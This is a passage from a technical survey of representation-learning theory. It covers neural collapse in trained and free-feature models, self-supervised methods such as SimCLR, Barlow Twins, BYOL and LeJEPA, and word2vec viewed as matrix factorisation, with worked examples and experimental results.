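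The saddle-avoidance theorems of the first section therefore imply that gradient descent on free features from a random start should end in collapse if it converges. Without weight decay the problem is harder, because the loss has no finite minimum and the weights grow without bound. Earlier work showed only that their direction converges to a critical point of a related problem, and that point could be a saddle. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves convergence to collapse for a special family of starts. The number of classes must be a power of two, and the initial singular vectors of W and H must come from a Hadamard matrix, which has entries of ±1 and orthogonal rows. Those vectors then stay fixed during training with cross-entropy, and only the singular values change, much as in the solvable linear networks.

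With eight or more classes, gradient descent from some starting points still moves away from the simplex at first, and from unfavourable ones it can stay near a saddle for arbitrarily long. Garrod and colleagues argue that random starting points near zero avoid this because the early dynamics push the weights towards the simplex.

### Proofs for trained weights

Three papers prove forms of collapse for the weights of a network. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) covers deep networks with a very wide first layer. *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) covers a three-layer network, and *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) covers a two-layer network.

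| Paper | Architecture | Data | Proved along the training path | Proved only for certain end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | First layer at least as wide as the number of examples, later layers never widening, two or more linear layers at the end | Inputs that the first layer maps to linearly independent vectors | Within-class collapse | Orthogonal class means and self-duality |
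| Wu and Mondelli | Infinitely wide first layer, finite second layer, linear last layer | Bounded inputs, with one coordinate that is nonzero and different for every example; equal classes | Within-class collapse | None |
| Min and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU network without biases, at least K units | Positive inner products within classes, negative ones between classes | One direction per class, orthogonal class means, self-duality after centring | None |

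Jacot and colleagues use squared loss. Let Z be the last hidden features and Y the labels, with one column per example, and let W be the last layer's weight matrix. Fitting the data means WZ ≈ Y, which does not constrain any part of Z that W maps to zero. If the last two layers are linear and balanced, meaning WᵀW = VVᵀ where V is the weight matrix of the layer before W, then Z has no such part. Z is then close to W⁺Y, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, so examples with the same label have nearly the same features.

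Weight decay produces the balance. In the first section's two-weight example, gradient flow kept u² − v² constant. With weight decay λ, the corresponding difference between linear layers shrinks like e^(−2λt). The network fits the data in time of order log(1/λ), but balancing takes time of order 1/λ. This agrees with the observation that collapse continues long after the training error reaches zero.

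For the class means to become orthogonal, the last weight matrix must stretch all K directions almost equally. The ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value is the L-th root of the same ratio for the product of the L linear layers. If the ratio for the product is 100, it is 10 for each of two layers but only 2.2 for each of six. Jacot and colleagues bound the ratio for the product only at solutions that are nearly optimal, or that fit the data and remain stable at large step sizes. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with one to six linear layers on top of a ResNet, adding layers brought the class means much closer to orthogonal but barely affected within-class collapse. The theorem would require a first layer of 50,000 units for CIFAR-10, far wider than those used in practice.

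Wu and Mondelli prove, without assuming balanced layers, that any point with a small gradient and a small loss is close to within-class collapse. They also prove that gradient flow with added noise reaches such points if the regularisation is weak enough. Their assumptions do not require the labels to depend on the inputs, so the theorem also covers shuffled labels. Within-class collapse on the training set is therefore as weak a sign of useful features as an optimal rate reduction.

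Wu and Mondelli show that collapse can accompany good predictions. When they add the assumption that a linear function separates each class from the rest, and train in two stages, the test error vanishes as the training set grows. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and robustness improved as collapse progressed, and suggested that collapse contributes to the improvement. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 whose features collapsed on CIFAR-10's training images did not show the same collapse on its test images.

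Min and colleagues analyze how a ReLU network trains with cross-entropy and no weight decay. From a small, balanced initialization, each unit first turns towards the examples of one class while its weights remain tiny, so the features of different classes become orthogonal. Later, cross-entropy drives each class towards the direction with the largest margin. The theorem also requires conditions on the data and the initial directions.

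These features collapse in direction but not in length. In the first section's example, inputs 1 and 3 are in the same class, and a ReLU layer without biases maps them to v and 3v, so tr Σ_W does not vanish unless a later step normalises their lengths. The condition on the data is also strict. Raw images cannot meet it because their pixel values, and therefore their inner products, are never negative. Min and colleagues report that simple real data satisfies it approximately.

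### Lower-rank solutions can beat collapse

Free features followed by a single weight matrix may be too simple a model of a deep network. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) place several weight matrices with ReLU units after the free features and apply weight decay to all of them. They prove that full collapse is not optimal under squared loss if there are at least three matrices and ten classes, or at least four matrices and six classes.

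The reason is the cost of passing information through many layers. The least total weight decay needed to build a matrix from L factors is proportional to

s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …,

where the s are its singular values. Compare a matrix with ten singular values of 1 and one with five singular values of √2, which have the same total of squares. For L = 1 both sums are 10. For L = 4, the first is still 10 and the second is 5.9. As L grows, the cost approaches the number of nonzero singular values. Collapse with orthogonal class means needs K of them in every layer.

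Súkeník and colleagues construct a solution with lower loss. For ten classes, they take five points and assign each class a different one of the ten possible pairs. In the middle layers, a class's feature vector is nonzero only in the directions of its two points, so the features have rank 5. Each unit in the last hidden layer gives weight −1 to two points and +1 to the other three, then adds the weights of the two points in a class's pair. The sum is 2 if the pair contains neither negative point, and 0 or −2 otherwise. After the ReLU, the class features have rank 10 again, which is enough to fit the labels.

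This solution still has within-class collapse, but the classes are not arranged as a simplex. The centred features of each class have a cosine of −0.43 with three other classes and 0.05 with the remaining six, whereas a simplex would give −0.11 with all nine. The paper also proves that every global optimum of the model has within-class collapse in the last layer.

Gradient descent often finds low-rank solutions. With four weight matrices and ten classes, the middle layers of the free-feature model reached ranks of 5 to 8 and a lower loss than collapse. In a ResNet with five extra layers and ordinary weight decay on every weight, the class means had rank 5 to 7 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they had rank 8 or 9 in the third extra layer, but this needed a weight decay of 0.08, whereas Papyan and colleagues used 0.0005 on that dataset. Collapse became more common with weaker weight decay and wider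 layers, even though its loss is higher.

### Why training still tends to collapse

*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extends the challenge to cross-entropy. With linear layers after the free features, collapse is not optimal when there are four or more classes and three weight matrices, or six or more classes and two weight matrices. Cross-entropy requires only that the correct class have the highest score, and two dimensions are enough for that. If the classes sit at different points on a circle and each weight vector points at its own class, the correct class scores highest on every example.

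This does not contradict Jacot and colleagues' theorem, which also involves linear layers. Under squared loss, the output must match K independent label vectors, so no layer in a linear stack can have rank below K. Súkeník and colleagues' construction avoids this restriction because its last ReLU raises the rank.

Garrod and Keating show why training can end in collapse anyway. With weak weight decay, some collapsed solutions have no direction of negative curvature, so the theorems about strict saddles no longer imply that training will escape them. When the layers are wide, collapsed solutions also form a family of higher dimension than low-rank ones. For ten classes, its dimension approaches 1.8 times that of a rank-5 family as the width grows. Collapse also became more likely with width in simulations, which is consistent with this argument. But the dimension of a family does not determine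 how many starting points lead to it, and Garrod and Keating present the argument as a heuristic. They expect that a full explanation will have to account for the training path and the scale of the starting weights.

Residual connections remove much of the weight penalty that favours low rank. A plain layer must carry the whole signal through its weights, while a residual layer's weights only have to produce what the layer adds to its input. Suppose a network with one weight per layer must turn 1 into e. With L residual layers, each of weight 1/L, the output is (1 + 1/L)^L, which approaches e as L grows, and the squared weights add up to only 1/L.

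Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, use this effect to prove that the global optima of such networks approach full collapse as depth L grows. The distance to collapse shrinks roughly like 1/√L, so halving it takes about four times as many layers. The theorem requires distinct training examples, and for transformers it also requires identical contexts to have the same label. The latter condition excludes ordinary language modelling, where one context can have many continuations.

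The proof describes only the end point. It builds a network that moves one training example at a time to its collapsed position, and nobody expects training to work that way. It also assumes one weight matrix per residual block. Standard blocks have two, and with two the total weight-decay penalty no longer vanishes. The result then holds only if the weight decay outside the last layer shrinks with depth, and on some datasets constant weight decay prevents collapse. In experiments on two image datasets and one dataset of film reviews, networks of 2 to 34 blocks trained by gradient descent came closer to collapse as depth increased. The averages exclude transformer runs that failed to converge.

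### Depth, activation and weight decay in practice

In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) measured when collapse occurs in small networks. Rupa counted a network as collapsed once the ratio tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B fell below 0.01, or below 0.05 for settings that could not reach the stricter limit. Each network trained for 200 epochs with cross-entropy and then with squared loss. Cross-entropy alone did not produce collapse within 600 epochs. The ratio stayed above 0.076, although training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 10.

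Weight decay had the clearest effect. Fully connected ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST, took this long to collapse:

| Weight decay | Epochs until collapse |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 380 |
| 0.00005 | 290 |
| 0.0001 | 297 |
| 0.0005 | No collapse; the ratio stalled near 0.03 |

Papyan and colleagues used the harmful value on most of their datasets, but with a different optimiser and different architectures, so no single value is the limit for every setup. The optimiser matters too. Rupa cites a proof that the form of weight decay in AdamW, a popular optimiser, prevents convergence to collapse.

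Networks with seven hidden layers took 340 epochs to collapse, against 297 for five. Because networks with three layers took 250, Rupa concludes that an intermediate depth is fastest, but the shallow networks had to meet only the looser limit. Widening the layers from 128 units to 1,024 cut the time to collapse from 383 epochs to 257. ReLU and a leaky variant reached a ratio of 0.01. Among smoother activations, tanh and GELU reached only 0.05, and SiLU stalled just above that. Most settings had three runs.

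The average length of the feature vectors at collapse varied little with width or weight decay. It was about 1.05 for the fully connected networks on MNIST and 5.87 for a ResNet. When Rupa multiplied the features by 0.3 or 3 before the second stage, their length returned to the same value, so the length is a property of the solution that training approaches. It is of little use for predicting collapse in advance, because it falls at the same time as the within-class variation.

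### Classes of unequal size

Papyan and colleagues used balanced datasets, which the simplex arrangement of class means requires but within-class collapse does not. When the features are free variables and the last layer is fixed, finding the best feature vector is the same strictly convex problem for every example in a class, so they all have the same solution regardless of class size.

The arrangement of the classes does change. Garrod and colleagues describe work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues (2022), who derived the optimum for unequal classes under cross-entropy with vanishing weight decay. The scores still form a simplex, but the weights and features that produce them do not. Suppose there are three classes and the first has R times as many examples as each of the other two. The formula gives these angles between the two small classes:

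| R | Between their weight vectors | Between their class means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120° | 120° |
| 10 | 94° | 141° |
| 100 | 62° | 157° |

As R grows, the weight vectors of the small classes merge (minority collapse), while their features move to opposite sides. Self-duality also fails, so a test for the symmetric simplex would reject a network that had reached its optimum exactly. Garrod and Keating show that in deep linear models this unequal arrangement is also worse than solutions of lower rank.

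## Self-supervised learning on images

Neural collapse needs class labels, because the labels determine which features shrink together. Self-supervised learning instead uses pairs of views, made by randomly cropping, recolouring or blurring the same photograph twice, and trains the network to give both views similar features. If similarity were the only goal, a network could meet it perfectly by mapping every image to the same point. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR avoid this complete collapse by also pushing apart the features of views from different photographs, known as negative pairs. Barlow Twins and VICReg instead penalise features that vary too little or duplicate each other. BYOL does neither, and complete collapse is a global optimum of its loss, but training avoids it.

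### The optimum for a contrastive loss

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) derives the optimal features by treating every possible view as a point in a graph. The weight w_xx′ between two views is the probability that a random photograph produces that pair, and w_x is the sum of w_xx′ over all x′. The normalised weights w_xx′/√(w_x·w_x′) form a matrix Ā.

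Suppose each view gets k features f(x), and let F be the matrix whose row for x is √w_x·f(x). Minimising ‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² is the problem that opened this report, with k features per input instead of one. The solution consists of the top k eigenvectors of Ā, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation. Expanding the square gives a constant plus

L(f) = −2·E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

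where the first average runs over positive pairs and the second over independently drawn views. A network can minimise this spectral contrastive loss on samples, so nobody has to build the graph, which would be impossibly large.

A simple example has four equally common views, one from each of two cat photographs and two dog photographs. In one positive pair out of a thousand, a view is paired with the view of the other animal of the same species, and in the rest it is paired with itself. The eigenvalues of Ā are 1, 1, 0.998 and 0.998. With two features, the optimum gives both cats one vector and both dogs another at right angles to it, so a linear probe can separate the species even though the network was trained without labels.

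HaoChen and colleagues prove more generally that the probe's error is at most of order α/ρ², up to logarithmic factors. Here α is the lowest possible error rate when guessing the class from a single view, and ρ measures how many connections one must cut to split the graph into k/2 pieces. The theorem assumes that the network can represent a global minimiser and that training has found one.

### When many solutions tie

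In the example, ‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² is 1.992 at the optimum. Features that group each cat with a dog reach 1.996, but are useless for telling the species apart. If the views of different photographs never coincide, Ā is the identity matrix and both arrangements score exactly 2, so minimizing the loss does not favor the useful one.

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that this problem is general. If no two inputs share a view and there are far fewer features than inputs, one can reassign the features among the inputs so that the contrastive loss does not rise but a linear probe performs little better than guessing. In their simplest example, the inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and the label depends on the first few entries. A view multiplies all the other entries by a random number between 0 and 1. The signs still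 identify the original input, so no two inputs share a view.

| Features | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Nonlinear network, trained with Adam | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear network has the worst loss of the five but nearly the best accuracy, because it cannot represent the useless solutions that a more flexible model can.

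To test whether real views overlap, Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class a view came from. It was right on more than 99.5% of new views. One of their bounds then implies that the top 129 eigenvalues of the graph over these images all lie within about 0.01 of each other, so the eigenvalues barely separate the eigenvectors that a 128-feature optimum should contain from the 129th.

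This is weaker evidence against the spectral theory than it appears, because HaoChen and colleagues' theorem concerns the graph over all possible photographs, where near-duplicates are common. They had already pointed out that the graph over a finite dataset is nearly empty. This defence does not apply to a second experiment, in which Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image so that views could not overlap even in principle. Two flexible architectures, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, reached a much lower loss than a ResNet-18, but their probe accuracy fell close to chance. The ResNet ignored the added pixels, and its accuracy was unaffected.

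Later work has tried to include the architecture in the theory. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that a model of limited capacity can recover the clusters that suit its architecture while ignoring the others, so it needs far fewer features than there are clusters. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the positive pairs are not diverse enough, more data does not help, and the contrastive loss recovers the geometry of the underlying variables only if the model's structure is also constrained.

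### How training chooses

In their 2023 paper on stepwise learning, Simon and colleagues worked out which of the tied solutions training selects in a simplified version of Barlow Twins. The network is linear, with d features f(x) = Wx. Let Γ be the average of ½(xx′ᵀ + x′xᵀ) over positive pairs (x, x′). Its large eigenvalues belong to directions in which images differ strongly from one another but the two views of an image agree. The loss is

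‖WΓWᵀ − I‖²,

which rewards features that agree across views and are uncorrelated with each other. Gradient flow gives

dW/dt = −4(WΓWᵀ − I)WΓ.

Suppose first that the starting weights are aligned, meaning that the right singular vectors of W are eigenvectors of Γ. They then stay fixed, and the singular value s of a mode with eigenvalue γ obeys

ds/dt = 4γs(1 − γs²).

The quantity u = γs² is an eigenvalue of WΓWᵀ and satisfies du/dt = 8γu(1 − u), so it follows the same kind of sigmoid as a mode in a linear network. From a small start, u grows like e^(8γt) and reaches about half its final value at

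τ = −log(s²(0)γ)/(8γ).

The loss is the sum of (1 − u)² over the d modes, so it starts near d and drops by 1 each time the network learns a mode.

For example, if two modes with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1 both start at s = 0.001, the first reaches its halfway point at t = 4.6 and the second at t = 20.1. At t = 10, the first mode is complete but u for the second is only 0.0003, so the loss plateaus at 1. The singular values end at 1/√γ, which is 1.58 for the first mode and 3.16 for the second.

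An image has many more directions than a network has features, and any d eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues can bring the loss to zero. All these solutions are global minima, so the theorems about saddles cannot tell us which one training reaches. Suppose the network has only one feature, with weights w₁ and w₂ along the two eigenvectors above. Dividing one weight's equation by the other's shows that

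w₂/w₂(0) = (w₁/w₁(0))^(γ₂/γ₁)

throughout training. From (0.001, 0.001), w₁ grows about 1,600-fold, but w₂ grows only by the fourth root of that, about sixfold. Training ends at (1.58, 0.006), which is almost purely the top mode. From (0.5, 0.5), it ends at (1.55, 0.66), a mixture of the two modes that also has zero loss.

The top modes also need the smallest squared weights, since each mode needs 1/γ, which is 2.5 for the first mode and 10 for the second. Simon and colleagues prove that the solutions built from the top d eigenvectors are exactly those with the smallest total squared weight among all solutions with zero loss.

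For a general small start, with weights not aligned with the eigenvectors, they give an informal derivation instead of a proof. Near zero, the weights along an eigenvector grow like e^(4γt), so the top modes grow fastest. As each mode finishes growing, it fills one dimension of the feature space and stops the growth of weaker modes there. If the starting weights have scale α, the leftover from a weaker mode k in the dimension filled by mode j is of order α^(1 − γ_k/γ_j). This vanishes as α shrinks, but very slowly if the two eigenvalues are close. With eigenvalues of 0.4 and 0.39, the start (0.001, 0.001) leads to about (1.22, 1.02), so even this small a start hardly selects the top mode.

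The solution also applies to very wide networks in the lazy regime, where the neural tangent kernel gives the inner products. Training from a small initialization then finds the zero-loss function with the smallest norm under the kernel. Within the model, this answers Saunshi and colleagues' objection, because the kernel depends on the architecture and determines which solution training finds among those with the same loss. A lazy network's hidden features hardly change, but the features in this theory are the network's outputs, which do change.

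### From the linear model to ResNet-50

Simon and colleagues tested the theory on increasingly realistic networks. In the simplest test, a linear model learned ten features from 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 crops, starting from random weights with a scale of 10⁻⁷ and no special alignment. The loss and eigenvalues closely followed the formulas, which supports the informal step as well as the exact solution. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units also learned in steps.

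They then trained a deeper network, ResNet-50, with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg on the STL-10 image dataset. With small starting weights, the eigenvalues of the features rose in steps, one after another, under all three losses. Hidden layers showed steps at the same times, although the theory covers only the output. The researchers had tuned the starting scale to make the steps clear without slowing training too much. With standard starting weights, the eigenvalues still separated into those that had grown and those that had not, but under Barlow Twins and VICReg several seemed to grow at once. They did not immediately see steps with BYOL.

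The steps support the theory only qualitatively. Linear networks trained on labels also learn in steps, so seeing steps in the eigenvalues does not show that a network is learning the eigenvectors this theory predicts. Testing that requires comparing the learned features with the predicted ones.

The initial kernel predicted the ResNets' features poorly. With the kernel after training, the comparison described earlier gave subspace alignments of 0.615 for Barlow Twins, 0.517 for SimCLR and 0.592 for VICReg, compared with 0.025 by chance. The theory therefore does not account for 40% to 50% of the learned subspace, even with a kernel that contains what the network has learned. Simon and colleagues expect that much of the gap comes from using only 1,000 image pairs.

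The three methods also learn features that only partly align with one another. The alignment was 0.504 between Barlow Twins and each of the other two, and 0.405 between SimCLR and VICReg, so a single predicted subspace could not match all three closely.

### Avoiding collapse without negative pairs

BYOL and its simpler relative SimSiam train a network to use the features of one view of an image to predict those of another. A small extra network, the prediction head, transforms the first view's features before the comparison. The second view's features are the target, which the update treats as constant (the stop-gradient). BYOL computes this target using a slowly moving average of the network's past weights. The network could still make perfect predictions by mapping every image to the same point.

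Training can leave this global minimum because the stop-gradient means that it no longer follows the slope of the loss. Suppose both views equal x, which has variance 1. The network has one weight w, the target network has one weight a, and the head multiplies by a fixed number p. The loss is ½(pw − a)², and the updates are

dw/dt = −p²w + pa, da/dt = β(w − a),

where β sets how quickly the target follows. At w = a = 0, the features have collapsed and the loss is zero. With p = ½ and β = 1, small weights nevertheless grow, at a rate of 0.175, and the loss rises with them. With p = 2, they shrink back to zero.

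*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general linear case for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the features of a whole input from those of a masked version. The target pushes each mode to grow, and the head's own output pulls it back. A mode escapes collapse if the ratio μ of the first effect to the second is greater than 1. In the example above, μ = 1/p. If the modes separate and the eigenvalues are real, the speed β affects how fast a mode grows or shrinks, but not which of the two happens. In this model, then, the moving average does not prevent collapse, although people often assume it does.

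In 810 runs on each of three tabular datasets, the number of modes expected to escape correlated with the effective rank of the learned features, a measure of how many directions the features use. The rank correlation was 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third, where the top eigenvalues are nearly tied.

The evidence from images is less direct. Starting the head close to the identity raised a JEPA's probe accuracy from 64.6% to 68.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.2% to 31.7% on a short ImageNet run. However, the estimated growth effect at the start of training was no different for this head than for the standard one. A difference appeared only after a few steps of training the head alone. Freezing the new head at its starting value made the features collapse and removed the whole gain. The head's training therefore matters, and a theory that assumes a fixed head and covers only the first moments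 near zero cannot explain how.

Wen and Li (2022), in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, prove a result about dimensional collapse, in which all the features carry the same information, for a nonlinear network with a trained head. Each image in their model contains either a strong or a weak pattern, repeated over several patches, and noise everywhere else. The two views receive different patches, so they share only the pattern. The network has two units with cubic activations and normalises each unit's output, which rules out constant features. Without a head, both units learn the strong pattern.

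The head starts as the identity matrix, and training changes only its off-diagonal entries. These let the prediction for one unit borrow from the other, and collapse is avoided as follows:

1. One unit learns the strong pattern first.
2. The head adds this unit's output to the prediction for the slower unit, which then has less need to learn the strong pattern itself. Wen and Li call this the substitution effect.
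3. Through the normalisation and the stop-gradient, the borrowed pattern enters the slower unit's gradient as a factor that speeds up its learning of the weak pattern. This is the acceleration effect.

The proof covers only two units and two patterns, and requires the head to learn more slowly than the rest of the network. A head of this kind achieved accuracy comparable to standard heads on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Its off-diagonal entries rose early in training and then fell, in many cases until the head was almost the identity again. Someone who examined only the trained network could easily conclude that the head had no effect.

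### LeJEPA and its predicted distribution

Another way to remove the collapsed optimum is to specify how the features should be distributed. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue for an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same variance in every direction. Part of their argument is that when a linear probe is fitted by least squares, the variance of its weights is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ of the features' covariance. For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal. For example, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while 1.5 and 0.5 give 2.67. For nonlinear probes, they prove that the Gaussian minimises a measure of error over tasks that are not known in advance. Uneven features may still be better for a particular task.

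LeJEPA adds a penalty called SIGReg to the usual loss term that pulls together the features of different views of an image. SIGReg projects a batch of features onto random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard normal distribution. LeJEPA needs no stop-gradient or separate target network, and it reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a large vision transformer. Its theorems identify the best feature distribution but do not show that training on the combined loss produces it.

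In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) measured the participation ratio of LeJEPA's learned features, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals the number of features when all directions have the same variance. For 64 features on 10,000 validation images, the ratio was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. Sampling noise cannot explain the shortfall, since 10,000 samples from an isotropic Gaussian would give about 63.6.

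One cause is that SIGReg is a weak test on small batches. Das and Chaudhari optimised batches of 256 feature vectors confined to 48 of the 64 dimensions, and the test accepted every one as isotropic. In such a batch, the variance along a random direction typically differs from 1 by about 0.10, little more than the 0.09 or so that sampling noise alone produces. Using more random directions does not change either number. With 1,024 samples, the noise halves and the test rejects the batches.

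The other cause is the objective itself. If all views of an image have features of the same length ρ, the term that pulls views together is proportional to the sum of ρ²D over the images, where D measures how much the directions of the views disagree. Suppose two images have D = 0.1 and D = 0.4, and the available lengths are 10 and 6. The sum is 24.4 if the first image gets the longer features and 43.6 if the second does. Training therefore gives shorter features to ambiguous images, which tend to lie in directions between classes. This makes length depend on direction, but the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian, so an isotropic Gaussian is not the optimum of the combined loss.

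They then replaced SIGReg with separate penalties that push the lengths and the directions towards the distributions they would have in a Gaussian. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 81.0%. Adding a penalty that made length and direction more independent lowered it to 80.0%. On the dataset where LeJEPA's participation ratio had reached 40, the ratio without that added penalty stayed between 49 and 53 from epoch 40 onwards. Spreading the variance more evenly was associated with better features, as Balestriero and LeCun predicted, but enforcing the full Gaussian was not.

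## Word embeddings and the geometry of concepts in language models

Self-supervised learning also works on text, where words that occur near each other take the place of two views of one photograph. A word embedding gives each word a vector. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced the best-known method, word2vec, in 2013. It learns these vectors by distinguishing pairs of words that occur near each other in real text from pairs drawn at random. The vectors capture more than this task seems to require. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is often closest to the vector for "queen".

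Because the inputs are single words, the loss depends only on the counts of words and word pairs in the text. A researcher with a formula for the learned vectors could compute a model's features from these counts without training the model.

### The optimum without a limit on dimensions

Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and let P_ij be the probability of drawing words i and j when sampling two words from the same short window of text. word2vec gives each word a vector w for when it is at the centre of a window and a second vector w′ for when it is a neighbour. With x = w_i·w′_j, each real pair adds log(1 + e^(−x)) to the loss, which pushes x up, and each random pair adds log(1 + e^x), which pushes x down.

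Suppose that each inner product could take any value, independently of the others. With k random pairs for every real one, words i and j contribute

P_ij·log(1 + e^(−x)) + k·P_iP_j·log(1 + e^x)

to the loss. This is lowest at

x = log(P_ij/(P_iP_j)) − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is zero if two words co-occur as often as chance predicts and positive if they co-occur more often. Levy and Goldberg proved this result in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), and *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) gives the short derivation used here.

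Real embeddings cannot reach this optimum. As *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out, the proof assumes at least as many dimensions as words, whereas a typical model has tens of thousands of words and a few hundred dimensions. The inner products therefore form a low-rank matrix, which can only approximate the PMI matrix.

The best low-rank approximation depends on how much each error counts. In the two-weight example that opened this report, the target was diag(4, 1), and the best single feature was (2, 0). If the error in the bottom-right entry counts ten times as much as the others, the best feature is about (1.83, 0.82), which mixes two directions that the original solution kept separate. The target is the same in both cases, so the target alone does not determine the low-rank solution.

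word2vec also weights errors unequally, because common pairs appear more often in training. Levy and Goldberg found that factorising their matrix by singular value decomposition, which weights all errors equally, did at least as well as word2vec on word similarity but worse on analogies. They conjectured that the weights were the reason. Rare pairs cause a further problem, since the PMI of two words that never co-occur is minus infinity. A least-squares fit therefore uses much of its capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur together.

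### A solvable approximation

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) change the loss before looking for its minimum. They give each word one vector instead of two and make two simplifications.

The first is to replace the loss with its Taylor approximation near x = 0, where log(1 + e^x) ≈ log 2 + x/2 + x²/8. With one random pair for each real one, and up to an overall factor and a constant, words i and j then contribute

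¼(P_ij + P_iP_j)(x − M*_ij)², where M*_ij = 2(P_ij − P_iP_j)/(P_ij + P_iP_j).

The matrix M* measures how far each word pair's co-occurrence departs from chance. A pair that co-occurs three times as often as chance predicts has an M* of 1 and a PMI of 1.10. A pair that never co-occurs has an M* of −2 and a PMI of minus infinity. M* and PMI nearly agree for pairs close to chance, but the entries of M* stay between −2 and 2, so rare pairs cannot dominate a least-squares fit.

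The second simplification weights each pair in inverse proportion to P_ij + P_iP_j, which removes that factor from the loss. The loss becomes a multiple of ‖WWᵀ − M*‖², where the rows of W are the word vectors. The solution consists of the top d eigenvectors of M*, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, and has the same form as the solution for the spectral contrastive loss in the previous section. The formula requires these eigenvalues to be non-negative, a condition easily met in practice. With 10,000 words, M* had 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues, and the model used only 200.

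Without the second simplification, the problem is a weighted factorisation. Finding the best low-rank solution for arbitrary weights is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. If the weight on each pair is a product g_ig_j, rescaling the rows and columns gives an ordinary factorisation, which can be solved efficiently. The original factor P_ij + P_iP_j has this form only if words occur independently, in which case there is nothing to learn. For other weights, gradient descent still trains a model, but there is no general formula for the result.

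Karkada and colleagues also solve for the path of training. If the starting weights are aligned with the top eigenvectors, the variance along eigenvector k follows a sigmoid from its starting value s² up to the eigenvalue λ_k, in a time of about

(1/λ_k)·log(λ_k/s²).

They argue that weights initialized to small random values align early and then follow the same path. They expect that this argument can be made rigorous but have not proved it. The model should therefore learn in steps, as the image models in the previous section did. Stopping training early leaves it with only the leading features, much as a smaller embedding dimension would.

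### The test on Wikipedia

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and the simplified model on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using the 10,000 most frequent words and 200-dimensional embeddings. In the simplified model, the singular values rose one after another as the formula predicts, even though training used small batches of data and starting weights that were not especially small. Word2vec's singular values followed a similar course, but the modes mixed slightly over time.

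An experiment on a smaller corpus applied the simplifications separately. The Taylor approximation barely changed the singular values until late in training, when the weights began to diverge under the original loss. The reweighting, which is the more drastic simplification, produced the clean separation between modes. It is therefore what makes the problem solvable, and the theory only approximately describes word2vec's stepwise learning.

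Word2vec and the simplified model learned closely matching features. In both models, the first principal component was associated with people's names, the second with government and the third with geography. Components 11 to 13 of word2vec corresponded to components 10 to 12 of the simplified model. By the hundredth component, neither model's features had a recognisable topic. Judging by squared overlaps between individual components, word2vec also matched the simplified model more closely than it matched a factorisation of positive PMI, which replaces negative entries with zero.

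The models also completed analogies and ranked word pairs by similarity. On the two similarity benchmarks, MEN and WordSim353, the score is the rank correlation with human judgements.

| Embedding | Analogies correct | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct factorisation of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
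| Least-squares fit to positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Least-squares fit to PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Factorising M* without any training comes within two percentage points of word2vec on analogies. The similarity scores are less informative, because positive PMI has different features but nearly matches word2vec on both benchmarks. The comparison of components is therefore better evidence than the benchmark scores that the theory identifies what word2vec learns.

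### Why word vectors form parallelograms

The formula lets us explain why analogies work in terms of word counts. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) do this in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, using a model in which every word has a list of binary attributes and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently.

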